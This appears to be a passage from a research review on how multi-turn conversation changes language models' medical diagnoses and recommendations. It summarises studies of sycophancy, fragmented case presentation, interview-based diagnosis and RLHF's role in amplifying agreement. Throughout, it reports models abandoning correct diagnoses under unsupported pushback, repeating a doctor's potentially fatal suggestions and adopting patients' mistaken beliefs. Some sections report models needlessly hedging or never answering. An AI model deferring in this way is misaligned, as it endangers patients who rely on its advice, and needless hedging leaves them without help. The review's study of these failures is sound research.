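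The loss varied widely between models. GPT-4o included the correct diagnosis 29.8 points less often after seeing the doctor's misleading list, while Gemini 3 Pro with high reasoning showed no loss. The list was in the same message as the case, so these figures show the effect of adding advice rather than of spreading it over several turns.

This experiment also covers recommended next steps, which are closer to treatment choices than exam diagnoses are. Clinicians rated the harm each misleading step could cause, from mild harm to death. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the potentially fatal steps in at least one of its 20 answers, compared with 25.9% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 11.1% for Gemini 3 Pro with high reasoning.

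These figures depend on the number of runs, and they include steps that a model would have recommended on its own. Lopez and colleagues avoided both problems by also measuring the increase over the model's answers without the doctor. The average share of the doctor's harmful steps that appeared in an answer rose by 34.2 percentage points for GPT-4o and by at most about half a point for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini would apparently have recommended most of the harmful steps in its answers anyway.

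The second experiment used real conversations, in which the model listed possible diagnoses and chose the most likely one. A doctor then argued for a different diagnosis, which was the correct one if the model had chosen wrongly and a plausible wrong one if it had chosen correctly. The researchers included only conversations in which the correct diagnosis was already on the model's list.

| Model | Switched to the correct diagnosis | Switched to the wrong diagnosis |
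|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 97.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26.3% | 6.2% |

GPT-4o switches its answer almost regardless of whether the argument for switching is correct, so its agreement with a doctor is nearly worthless as a second opinion. GPT-5 with reasoning is about four times as likely to accept a correct argument as an incorrect one, so its agreement is more informative, but it also rejects nearly three quarters of the correct arguments.

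Which version of GPT-5 is better depends on how often the doctor is right when the doctor and the model disagree. Suppose one of them always has the correct diagnosis. The version without reasoning ends up right more often if the doctor is right in more than about 40% of disagreements. If the doctor is right in only 20% of them, the version with reasoning ends up right 80% of the time, compared with 61% for the version without it. A model that rarely changes its answer may therefore be safer with an inexperienced user but less useful to a specialist.

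Reasons didn't always make an argument more persuasive. GPT-5 without reasoning gave up a correct diagnosis in 45.7% of conversations when the doctor explained the alternative and in 16.5% when the doctor merely stated it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so more often without an explanation (73.9%) than with one (42.9%), even though a bare assertion gives a model much less to evaluate. The explanations contained no new facts about the patient, so a careful model could have evaluated them against the case.

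### Patients who have already made up their minds

Patients often arrive with a diagnosis in mind. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, simulated such patients with GPT-4o mini, again using the 1,273 MedQA questions. After three rounds of conversation with the simulated patient, a model chose one of the four exam options. The patient described the case neutrally in the standard version, but in the biased version believed the most plausible wrong option, emphasised whatever supported it and played down the rest.

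The standard consultations are a valuable control because they show the effect of conversation without a mistaken patient. Accuracy was within six points of the ordinary exam format for all six models. With biased patients, it fell by 7 to 39 points compared with the standard consultations:

| Model | Standard patient | Biased patient | Errors that match the patient's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% | 46.7% |
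| ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% | 81.0% |

Zuo and colleagues compare the last column with 33.3%, the share of errors that would match the patient's belief if errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options. That baseline is too low because they chose the most plausible wrong option for the patient to believe, and models would probably choose it more often than the other two even if the patient hadn't mentioned it.

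This objection does not undermine the result for ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo. The model adopted the patient's mistaken answer in about 61% of all biased consultations but made errors of any kind in only 36% of standard ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro adopted the mistaken answer in 16% of biased consultations and made errors in 27% of standard ones, so the match between its errors and the patient's belief could partly reflect the difficulty of the questions. Its loss of seven points is better evidence of the patient's influence.

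All six models are old, and GPT-4o, the most accurate of them, lost 8.5 points. The simulated patients were also unusually persistent. The researchers note that ordinary patients can be vague or change their minds, so the experiment may overstate their effect. The biased patients mentioned the contrary facts but gave them less weight, so the two versions differ in emphasis as well as in stated belief.

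### Models released since mid-2026

There are few medical results for the newest models. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) tested several models with three turns of objections from a patient. One was Claude Sonnet 5, which was released at the end of June according to *Asclepius* (2026). Claude Sonnet 5 made 70.5% of its changes to the leading diagnosis over the three turns after the first objection. The share was 81.2% for Qwen3.5-27B and 54.1% for Gemma-3-27B. Gemma-3-27B's rate of changed diagnoses rose from 38.4% after one objection to 71.0% after three.

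The 70.5% figure measures when Claude Sonnet 5 changed its diagnosis, not how often. Its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed similar timing in Kim and colleagues' diagnostic cases, where about two thirds of its changes came after the first pushback. For these models, a single "I don't think that's right" is a useful test, and further objections mostly affect conversations where the first did not change the diagnosis.

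*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6, on coding, databases, mathematics and carrying out actions. When the user proposed a change to the task and then rejected it, accuracy was 8.06 points lower than in a conversation that never mentioned the change. When a single message contained both the proposal and the rejection, accuracy was 7.52 points lower than when the user stated the task directly. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from mentioning the rejected change, rather than from its place in the conversation.

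GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 kept at least 85% accuracy in every version of the coding tasks, so newer models can handle such withdrawals well, at least in coding. A medical version would be easy to run. After the model recommends restarting apixaban, the user could write, "Should she wait four weeks instead? Actually, ignore that," and then ask for the final recommendation. The withdrawn question contains no evidence, so it should not make the model more likely to recommend waiting.

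## When the clinical facts and the question arrive

In most of the experiments on follow-ups, the model had read the whole case before anyone challenged it. But the woman with the stomach ulcer might first ask whether to restart apixaban, then mention the ulcer in her next message and bring up her kidneys three messages later.

### Facts the user supplies and facts someone has to obtain

In some experiments, researchers split a written case into pieces and send the model one piece per turn. By the last turn, the model has all the facts it would have had in a single message. If its final answer is worse than its single-message answer by more than run-to-run variation, the conversation's structure caused the difference.

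In other experiments, the model starts with a brief complaint and must ask for the rest, or a member of the public decides what to type. If the kidney problem never comes up, the model is advising on a case without it. A doctor who read the same transcript might make the same mistake, so the cause is the missing information rather than the structure of the conversation.

Even when researchers supply every fact over nine turns, the model has seen only some of them when it answers at the second turn. As in the anticoagulant example, only its final answer can be compared fairly with a single-turn answer.

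### How MINT splits up a case

For *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, Fang, Chen and colleagues built MINT, a set of 1,035 multiple-choice cases that all ask for a diagnosis. MedQA supplied 600 of them, and the rest came from MedMCQA, two dermatology collections and a set of exam-style questions called MedBullets. The researchers prepared and tested each case as follows:

1. A language model, Qwen3-32B, cut the text into pieces that each held one type of information, such as past illnesses, vital signs or laboratory results.
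2. It reworded each piece as a complete sentence. A description of a 66-year-old man with fatigue, for instance, became one message with his age and sex and another with his complaint. The average case took about nine turns.
3. The researchers joined the pieces back together and gave them to the models in one message, to check that the cutting and rewording had not lost anything.
4. They then sent the pieces one at a time, with the question and answer options either before the first fact or after the last one.

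Accuracy averaged only 0.76% lower with the rejoined pieces than with the original text. GPT-5-mini scored 95.0% on the MedQA cases, down from 95.5%, a difference of three questions. The check compares averages, so it can't rule out that a few cases lost a decisive detail while others became clearer.

When the question came first, the model had instructions to wait if it didn't yet have enough information. At every turn, it could wait, answer or change an earlier answer. When the question came last, the model could only wait for it.

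### First answers and final answers

The table gives results for six of the eleven models on the MedQA cases:

| Model | Whole case in one message | Question first: first answer | Question first: final answer | Question first: never answered | Question last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 95.5% | 76.5% | 94.8% | 0.8% | 95.0% |
| o4-mini | 95.3% | 76.3% | 93.6% | 1.3% | 94.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.1% | 87.7% | 93.2% | 21.7% | 91.2% |
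| Med42 70B | 86.3% | 38.5% | 68.3% | 0.0% | 79.0% |
| MedGemma 27B | 78.3% | 73.1% | 76.4% | 50.3% | 75.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 53.3% | 36.2% | 29.8% | 27.2% | 50.2% |

GPT-5-mini's first answers were 19 points less accurate than its answers to the full case, but by its final answers the gap had shrunk to less than one point, or about four questions out of 600. The structure of the conversation therefore had almost no effect on GPT-5-mini's accuracy once it had all the information. But when the question came first, Med42 70B, a model trained for medicine, finished 18 points below its single-turn score, even though it had received every fact by then.

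In Claude Sonnet 4.6's row, the final accuracy and the share of unanswered cases add up to more than 100%, so the accuracies must exclude unanswered cases. If those count as failures, Claude got about 73% of cases right with the question first and about 89% with the question last. For MedGemma 27B, the same calculation gives 38% and 75%.

These structure effects are large, but most of the failures were missing answers rather than wrong ones. The published instructions allow a model to wait at every turn and don't indicate which fact is the last, so a cautious model may have kept waiting for more. A patient who got no recommendation would presumably ask for one.

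The number of turns made little difference. Fang and colleagues divided the MedQA cases into 4, 8, 12 or 16 turns. Accuracy stayed between 93.8% and 96.5% when the question came last, and first answers were right between 76.3% and 80.7% of the time when it came early.

### Answering too early

Fang and colleagues report that over 55% of first answers came within the first two turns, despite the instruction to wait. They give this figure alongside results for GPT-5-mini in conversations of 4 to 16 turns, and the first two turns can cover much of a four-turn case. They also report that 18.5% of first answers were wrong. Most were right, probably because the answer options narrow the choice so much that a few facts are often enough.

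Models differed widely in how early they answered. In nine-turn cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 first answered at turn 6.5 on average and GPT-5-mini at turn 3.7. Med42 70B answered 99.9% of cases as soon as it received the question and options, before it was given any information about the patient. These early answers were right on 38.5% of the MedQA cases, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the question and options must contain some hints.

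Models that waited longer generally gave more accurate first answers, which Fang and colleagues take as evidence that waiting improves accuracy. Comparing different models gives only weak evidence for this. Claude Sonnet 4.6 waits longer than Med42 70B but is also a better model, and a model that answers only when its confidence is high will leave the hardest cases unanswered, so its first answers come from easier cases. Comparing an early question with a late one gives stronger evidence because the model and the cases stay the same.

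An early answer can harm a patient in two ways. The patient may act on it and leave the conversation before the model can correct it. Or the model may keep the answer after later facts contradict it, as Med42 70B seems to have done with many of its guesses.

### Corrections and new errors

GPT-5-mini's recovery on the MedQA cases breaks down exactly. It replaced a wrong first answer with a right final one in 20.0% of cases and a right one with a wrong one in 1.7%:

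76.5% + 20.0% − 1.7% = 94.8%

Fang and colleagues divide the first share by the second to get a restoration rate, which here is 11.8. The rates for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were 11.1 and 10.3. A high rate partly reflects how many first answers were wrong and could be corrected. GPT-5-mini corrected about 85% of its wrong first answers and changed about 2% of its right ones to wrong ones. These percentages describe its behaviour better than the ratio does.

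The ratio is also unstable when new errors are rare. Claude's 0.6% corresponds to about three cases, so two more new errors would have cut its ratio from 10.3 to about 6. On three of the other four question sets, GPT-5-mini made no new errors, which leaves the ratio undefined.

The paper calls these changes self-correction, but they are closer to justified revisions because the model had received more facts about the patient. They therefore don't conflict with the experiments in which users merely objected and most models abandoned correct answers more readily than incorrect ones. GPT-5-mini can apparently use new evidence well, which is a separate skill from resisting pressure that comes without new evidence.

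Weaker models used the rest of the case badly. Qwen 2.5 3B changed 9.6% of its answers from wrong to right and 16.0% from right to wrong, so it was less accurate with the whole case than with part of it.

### When the laboratory results arrive

Fang and colleagues also changed the order of the facts. They took the 249 MedQA cases that include laboratory results, divided each into ten turns and put the results at turn 2, 5 or 10. The question again came either before all the facts or after them.

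GPT-5-mini was more likely to answer as soon as the results arrived if they arrived early. It gave its first answer at that turn in 75.0% of cases when the results arrived at turn 2, 13.9% when they arrived at turn 5, and 8.3% when they arrived at turn 10. The effect was stronger for diseases that doctors diagnose mainly from laboratory tests (88.0% at turn 2) than for others (45.5%). However, the percentages are consistent with a sample of only 36 cases, 25 in the laboratory group and 11 in the other, so the difference between the groups is uncertain. The difference between early and late placement is too large to be due to chance.

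It is tempting to conclude that early laboratory results cause wrong diagnoses, but GPT-5-mini's accuracy barely moved:

| Position of the laboratory results | GPT-5-mini, first answer | GPT-5-mini, final answer | Claude Sonnet 4.6, final answer | Claude Sonnet 4.6, question last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 2 | 76.8% | 95.1% | 80.9% | 93.5% |
| Turn 5 | 77.6% | 94.3% | 78.5% | 90.2% |
| Turn 10 | 77.1% | 96.8% | 71.1% | 92.4% |

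Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed an order effect in the opposite direction. When the question came first, its final accuracy was almost ten points lower with the results in turn 10 than with them in turn 2. A rise in unanswered cases from 7.2% to 12.9% could explain a little over half of that difference. When the question came last, the order of the facts made little difference to accuracy.

The paper's abstract warns of an accuracy drop of up to 23.3% and recommends saving important results for later turns. Only one pair of figures in its results matches that drop. With the laboratory results at turn 10 in both conversations, Claude's accuracy was 92.4% when the question came last and 69.1% for its first answer when the question came first. That gap reflects when the question was asked and how many facts Claude had when it answered, so it isn't evidence for holding back laboratory results.

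The direction of the effect also varied between specialties. When the results came last, the accuracy of GPT-5-mini's first answers rose from 64% to 91% in heart cases but fell from 65% to 48% in obstetric and gynaecological cases. There were only about a dozen heart cases and two dozen obstetric and gynaecological cases, so neither change is strong evidence by itself.

### Why general tasks show much larger losses

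The small losses of strong models in MINT are surprising because Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) found large losses in every model they tested for *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They split 600 instructions into pieces, covering six tasks: writing code, querying databases, calling software tools, solving maths problems, describing tables and summarising documents. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. In one maths problem, the user first asks only how long before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages give the number of snowballs he makes in an hour, how many melt and how many he needs.

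The fifteen models scored 39% lower on average when they received the pieces one at a time than when they received the original instruction. They kept 95.1% of their original performance when the pieces were rejoined in a single message, so the rewording explains little of the loss. Even GPT-4.1 fell from 96.6% to 72.6% on code and from 91.7% to 70.7% on maths.

Laban and colleagues ran every conversation ten times and split the loss into two parts. They define a model's aptitude on an instruction as the 90th percentile of its scores and its unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles:

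A = P₉₀
U = P₉₀ − P₁₀

Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability more than doubled, to about 50 points. So a model that fails in one conversation may well succeed in another with the same instruction. But this result is partly due to how aptitude and unreliability are measured. On a task scored as right or wrong, a model that succeeds in all ten runs has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 0. If it succeeds in only six, its aptitude is still 100, but its unreliability rises to 100. Four of the six tasks are scored this way, so a moderate fall in the success rate will appear mostly as a rise in unreliability.

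Premature answers seem to be part of the cause here too. On the code and maths tasks, conversations averaged a score of 30.9 when the model first proposed a solution in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. This comparison doesn't prove that waiting helps, because harder instructions might also provoke earlier attempts. A training experiment in *Found in Conversation* (2026) adds some support. Researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to defer its answer and to match its own single-turn behaviour at the end, and its accuracy when instructions came in pieces rose from 44.7% to 71.7%.

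Several differences between the two studies could explain why strong models recover in MINT:

- **The task.** A model in MINT can repair a wrong diagnosis by naming another option. A model that has written 40 lines of code on a false assumption has to find and rewrite everything that depends on it. Laban and colleagues expect the largest losses on tasks like this, where each new detail changes the whole solution. Two models translated documents a few sentences at a time without any loss, because a new sentence leaves the earlier translation intact.
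- **The warning.** MINT's instructions tell the model that it can wait. Laban and colleagues deliberately gave no hint that more information would follow.
- **The models.** GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are newer than anything Laban and colleagues tested. But o4-mini lost under two points in MINT, while o3, a reasoning model of the same generation, lost more than a third of its performance on the general tasks. Progress between generations is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

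Scoring probably doesn't explain why the losses were larger on general tasks than on MINT. Laban and colleagues ended a conversation as soon as the model proposed a correct solution, which gave it several chances, whereas MINT's final score depends on the answer after the last fact. The extra chances should have made the losses on general tasks smaller.

Short factual answers seem to fall between the two. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested ten models on five question-answering datasets. When the question arrived in pieces, the average F1 score, which measures the overlap between a model's answer and the reference answer, fell 17%, from 0.230 to 0.190.

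A request for treatment advice can resemble either kind of task. "Restart now, restart in four weeks or close the appendage?" is a choice from a list, like a question in MINT. If the user asks for a plan, the model has to choose a drug, a dose, a date and follow-up tests, and learning about the patient's kidneys at the fifth turn could change several of these. MINT's reassuring results may not carry over to such a plan, but clinicians would have to score the plans to test this.

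### When the model has to ask

A doctor has to find out most of the facts by asking. *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models* (Johri, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called CRAFT-MD to test whether models can do this. One language model plays a patient who knows the case and answers questions in everyday language. The model under test interviews the patient and then makes a diagnosis. The study used 2,000 cases and models that are now old, the best of which was GPT-4.

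GPT-4 chose the right diagnosis from four options in 82.0% of cases when it read the written case and in 62.7% when it had to interview the patient. To find out why, Johri and colleagues condensed each interview into a single paragraph and gave that to the model instead. The paragraph contained only what the patient had revealed, so its score makes it possible to divide the loss:

| Model | Written case | Interview | Summary of the interview | Loss that remains with the summary | Loss that the summary removes |
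|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.0% | 62.7% | 66.9% | 15.1 points | 4.2 points |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.7% | 46.7% | 50.7% | 15.0 points | 4.0 points |
| Mistral 7B (v2) | 63.7% | 42.6% | 51.3% | 12.4 points | 8.7 points |
| Llama 2 7B | 39.5% | 31.9% | 33.5% | 6.0 points | 1.6 points |

The loss that remains comes mainly from facts the model never obtained, so it isn't a structure effect. Some of it may come from the patient's everyday wording, since all the written cases used medical terms and few of the interviews did. The loss the summary removes is a reasonable estimate of the structure effect, and for GPT-4 it was about a fifth of the total. When GPT-4 had to name the diagnosis without options, its accuracy dropped from 48.6% to 26.4%, and the summary recovered less than one percentage point.

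Dermatologists who read a sample of the skin disease interviews found that GPT-4 had gathered a complete history in 71% of them. The questions it did ask were useful. Its accuracy with four options was only 52.0% when it had just the patient's opening description.

In *MedRoundsQA*, Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with fifteen more recent models, 1,387 cases and no answer options. They turned each case into a standard record with up to 24 types of information. A model either read the record or started with a brief note from the patient's chart and interviewed a simulated patient over at most 20 turns. Accuracy was 13 to 39 percentage points lower after an interview than after reading the record. The best model, Kimi K2.5, fell from 72.0% to 41.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 63.5% to 24.7%.

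The models obtained only 10% to 37% of the facts in the records. Mohamed and colleagues write that the gap between the two scores isolates the effect of interaction. That is true, but the effect includes the models' failure to ask for facts. The study can't show how much of the gap is due to the structure of the conversation without a comparison like Johri and colleagues' summaries.

Missing facts can't fully explain the errors either. Kimi K2.5 obtained just 14% of the facts, while HuatuoGPT, a medical model, obtained 37% and was less accurate (35.9%). A well-chosen question can be more useful than many routine ones. Longer interviews didn't help much. The models' questions became more relevant, but most models' accuracy levelled off after about 6 to 12 turns. The researchers examined 943 failed interviews and judged that models had missed decisive questions in 30% of them. In 40%, the model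 hedged or suggested further tests even though it had enough evidence for a diagnosis.

Three resident physicians interviewed the same simulated patient about 60 difficult cases. They averaged 29 correct diagnoses (48%) in about seven turns, while five models averaged 16 (27%) in about twelve. So a better result was possible in the interview format, although the five models didn't include Kimi K2.5, the strongest in the main test. The physicians may have asked better questions or made better use of the answers. Testing the physicians on the full records as well would help separate these explanations.

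### When the public decides what to type

Chatbot users are usually members of the public, not physicians or simulated patients. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they would normally use at home. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios, then chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed conditions that might explain the symptoms. The choice of what to do is a recommendation about where to seek care, rather than a diagnosis or a choice of treatment.

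| Measure | Model given the whole scenario | Participants using a model |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

Participants without an assigned model chose the right course of action about as often and were more likely to name a relevant condition.

In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of the conversations, compared with about 95% when they had the whole scenario. Participants then left many of those conditions out of their answers. This second loss, of more than 30 points, was larger than the first, but it happened after the model had replied, so it is a failure of communication rather than a change in what the model recommended.

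Missing information probably explains much of the earlier loss. Of the 30 conversations Bean and colleagues examined, 16 began with only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those the user added more symptoms later. The structure of the conversation could still explain some of the loss. In two conversations, the model started with a correct suggestion and then added wrong ones after the user supplied more details. Chance or small differences in wording may also have mattered. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar messages, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

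The participants used these models in 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. Bean and colleagues also repeated the trial with language models in place of the participants. These simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real ones, and how well they did on a scenario had no clear relationship to how well real people did on it. The interviews with simulated patients in CRAFT-MD and MedRoundsQA are therefore probably a poor guide to how much real patients would leave out.

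## Why earlier turns influence later answers

If a model tends to recommend something different when the same facts and options are spread over several turns, something else in the conversation must cause the difference, unless the experiment has a fault like the one that may explain the coin-flip scores.

### Four explanations

A model may build on its own earlier reply, since text that recommends a treatment usually goes on to support it. A recommendation made too early could therefore influence later ones. An experimenter can test this by replacing the model's first reply with one that recommends the opposite. If the explanation is right, the final recommendation should shift toward the one in the replacement.

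Training may have rewarded agreement. Developers train chat models partly on people's ratings of replies, so a model will learn to agree if people give higher ratings to replies that agree with them. If so, the model should move towards whatever view the user expresses, and do so more after this training than before it.

A model may treat a repeated question as a hint that its first answer was wrong. People seldom ask again when an answer satisfies them, so a correction probably often follows "Are you sure?" in the text that models learn from. The hint should be much weaker if the user gives a harmless reason for asking again, such as "Sorry, I closed the window before I could read your answer."

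A model may also use facts less well when they are scattered through a long conversation. If so, restating all the facts in the last message should restore the recommendation the model gives when it receives them in a single message, even with the earlier turns still in place.

These explanations can all be true at once. Building on an earlier reply makes a model keep its recommendation, while agreeing with the user or responding to hints makes it change.

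### Falling scores in real patient threads

In *ThReadMed-QA*, Munnangi and Savage (2026) tested whether models' own earlier replies cause errors in their later answers. The test used 238 threads from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified health professionals answer patients. The threads contained 948 questions, at least three per thread. Five models answered each patient's questions in order, with the conversation so far in their input.

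GPT-4o then compared every reply with the physician's. A reply scored 100 if it matched the physician's explanation, next steps, urgency and safety warnings, 50 if it was useful but incomplete, and 0 if it was wrong or dangerous. Because the score depends partly on next steps and urgency, the test resembles a request for a recommendation more than most exam questions do.

Every model scored lower on the third question than on the first:

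| Model | First question | Third question | Decline | Third question, after physicians' replies | Share of decline that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.2 | 59.0 | 16.2 | 50.0 | 156% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.3 | 47.3 | 25.0 | 50.8 | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 58.2 | 50.2 | 8.0 | 45.4 | 160% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.3 | 42.6 | 8.7 | 45.6 | 66% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.1 | 40.1 | 7.0 | 35.7 | 164% |

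The paper's discussion gives losses of 11% for GPT-5 and 27.5% for Claude Haiku, but the scores in its table imply about 22% and 35%.

The decline alone doesn't show that conversation structure has an effect, because the third question differs from the first and may be harder. For example, some later messages are little more than thanks, and the physician replied with new warnings that a model could hardly have predicted.

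The last two columns come from a control in which Munnangi and Savage replaced the model's own replies in the history with the physicians' replies. If a model's own mistakes caused the decline, this should have undone it. Claude Haiku recovered only about 3.5 points, so 86% of its decline remained. Gemini recovered about three points, which could be chance. GPT-5, GPT-4o and Llama did worse with the physicians' replies than with their own, so their shares exceed 100%.

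This is surprising because the patients wrote their follow-up questions in response to the physicians' replies, which should have given those replies an advantage. For example, a question about "the second test you mentioned" makes sense after the physician's reply but might not after the model's.

Munnangi and Savage attribute the remaining decline mainly to harder questions. That can't explain why GPT-5 lost another nine points in the control, because both versions used the same questions. The length of the earlier replies might explain this loss. Physicians' replies averaged 62 words and GPT-5's averaged 386. A model that adapts to the conversation's style would write less after a physician's short replies and leave out more of the points the judge scores. Comparing the length of the model's replies in the two versions would test this.

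The control is good evidence that models' own mistakes are not the main cause of the decline. Still, for four of the five models, changing the earlier replies changed the scores by more than chance would explain.

The judge, GPT-4o, may have caused some of the decline. It was given the current question and the two answers to it, but not the earlier conversation. It could therefore penalise a model for omitting a warning that the model had given two turns earlier, which can't happen on the first question. Munnangi and Savage did not check the judge's scores against physicians' ratings, and leave this to future work. The reference answers come from a forum where physicians reply briefly and without examining the patient, so an answer that differs from them isn't always wrong.

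### Two measures of inconsistency within a conversation

Munnangi and Savage also introduce a Conversational Consistency Score (CCS), based on the gap between a model's best and worst reply in each thread:

CCS = 1 − average of (highest score − lowest score)

To calculate the CCS, the paper scores each reply as 0, 0.5 or 1 and multiplies the result by 100. Llama had the highest CCS, at 63.9, mainly because 72% of its replies were partially correct. GPT-5 scored 51.5 and Claude Haiku scored 45.2.

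The gap between the best and worst reply tends to widen as a conversation gets longer, even if the model's reliability stays the same. Across all turns, 41.2% of GPT-5's replies were correct, 47.5% partially correct and 11.3% wrong. If each reply were drawn independently from that mix, the expected CCS would be 49 for three turns, 38 for four and 27 for six. CCS therefore can't be compared between datasets with conversations of different lengths.

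The CCS should be compared with the score a model would get if each reply were drawn independently from its overall mix of replies. In the test set, 129 threads have three questions, 48 have four, 21 have five and 40 have six or more. For threads of these lengths, independent draws would give GPT-5 a CCS of about 41. Its actual score was 51.5, so its replies varied less within a thread than independent draws would. Claude Haiku gave both a correct and a wrong reply in 27.7% of conversations, compared with about 36% expected from independent draws.

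The other measure, the Error Propagation Rate (EPR), is the chance that a wrong reply follows a wrong reply:

EPR = P(next reply wrong | this reply wrong)

After a wrong reply, GPT-5 had a 38.6% chance of giving another wrong one, compared with 6.3% after a correct reply. The ratio was 6.1 for GPT-5 and between 1.9 and 4.2 for the other models. Munnangi and Savage interpret this as errors compounding.

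Some threads may simply be harder than others. Suppose a model answers 45% of questions wrongly in one fifth of threads and 1% wrongly in the rest, and no reply affects any other. A wrong reply probably comes from one of the hard threads, so the next reply is also wrong 41% of the time. After a right reply, the next is wrong only 6% of the time. These figures are close to GPT-5's, although no error in the example causes another.

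The control with physicians' replies could separate the two causes because it keeps the model's wrong replies out of the conversation history. If wrong answers still cluster as strongly in that control, the thread is causing the clustering rather than the model's earlier mistakes.

### Hiding the model's first answer

Hiding a model's first answer is a more direct way to test whether the model builds on it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) did this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, the study that compared models with an ideal Bayesian observer. They asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was correct for a city. In a second message, they gave the answer of a fictitious other model, or left that answer blank, and asked for a final choice. The model could see its own first answer in half the versions, while "xx" replaced it in the rest.

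Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when its first answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. When its first answer was visible and the other model's was blank, it never changed. When its first answer was hidden and the other model's was blank, the changes came from sampling and small differences in wording, so they show how often Gemma's answer would vary without an earlier answer in the conversation.

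This is strong evidence that seeing its first answer tends to make a model keep that answer. But Gemma 3 12B is small, and its first answer was a single letter, whereas a reply about apixaban would contain reasons and caveats. The reasons might make a model less likely to change its recommendation, and the caveats might make it more likely to do so.

In a medical version, using the notation from the apixaban illustration, the experimenter would keep F, A, B and C fixed. In some sessions they would replace R₁ with a reply that recommends restarting, and in others with one that advises caution. They would then compare the final recommendations. The replies should be equally long and contain no facts about the patient beyond those in F.

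### Training on human approval

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) provided early evidence for the training explanation. It found that replies which affirm the user's views tend to get higher ratings, both from people and from the models that developers train to predict people's preferences. Learning from such ratings can make a model agree more, but how much more depends on the training.

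Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when the training increases agreement. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce replies that earn a high predicted rating, called the reward, without moving too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, the new probability of a reply y to a prompt x is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(β r(x, y)) / Z

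where π₀ is the probability before this training, r is the reward and β is how strongly the training pursues reward. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a user states a false belief and the model agrees with it 20% of the time before this training. If every reply that agrees earns one point more than every reply that corrects the user, agreement rises to 40% with β = 1 and 65% with β = 2. If the model originally agrees only 1% of the time, it rises to 3% and 7%. When β is small, the change is approximately

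β × p(1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting)

where p is the original rate of agreement. The product p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half, so the same bias in ratings does most damage where the model was undecided. Close treatment decisions are therefore a likely place for it to show, although the theory concerns agreement with false beliefs and neither side of a close decision is false. In their experiments, the researchers found that such gaps in reward were common and changed the model's behaviour in every configuration they considered.

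Newer evidence suggests that the user's approval is only part of the explanation. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (October 2026), Shapira, Cheng and Orgad gave two GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 general exam questions that the models had answered correctly. They added a claim that a plausible wrong option was right, and varied who made it.

The models followed the user's unsupported claim more often than a neutral third party's, so the user has some special influence. But they followed an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a lookup tool, much more often than they followed the user. When the user and a more credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's.

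The researchers also told the models who would see the answer, either the user or only a private grader checking the facts. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases. This counts against the idea that a model agrees in order to please a user who will read the answer. The habit could still come from training, since a model that has learned to give weight to users' claims might do so whether or not the user will see the answer.

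The model that adopted users' suggestions more often also adopted trustworthy sources' suggestions more often. In a test where half the suggestions were correct, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a trustworthy source's 27% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% and 98% of the time. Opus 5 would be harder to mislead about apixaban, but it might also be less likely to accept a correct warning from a pharmacist.

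### Repeated questions and expressions of doubt

Repeating a question word for word seems to have little effect on accuracy. In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 1.5 Flash each of 500 maths questions nine times in a row, and its accuracy differed by only 0.2 to 2.8 points between turns. When they instead wrote "Think again" after each answer, accuracy on a larger set of these questions fell from 40.7% to as low as 30.1%. With "You are wrong", it fell from 41.0% to 29.1%.

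So the model doesn't appear to treat repetition as a sign of error, although stable average accuracy can hide changes to individual answers. An explicit request to think again might act as a hint that the first answer was wrong, or it might just prompt a different answer because one usually follows such a request. Stating the harmless reason for asking again would help separate these possibilities, as would testing newer models, some of which lose almost no accuracy after a neutral request to reconsider.

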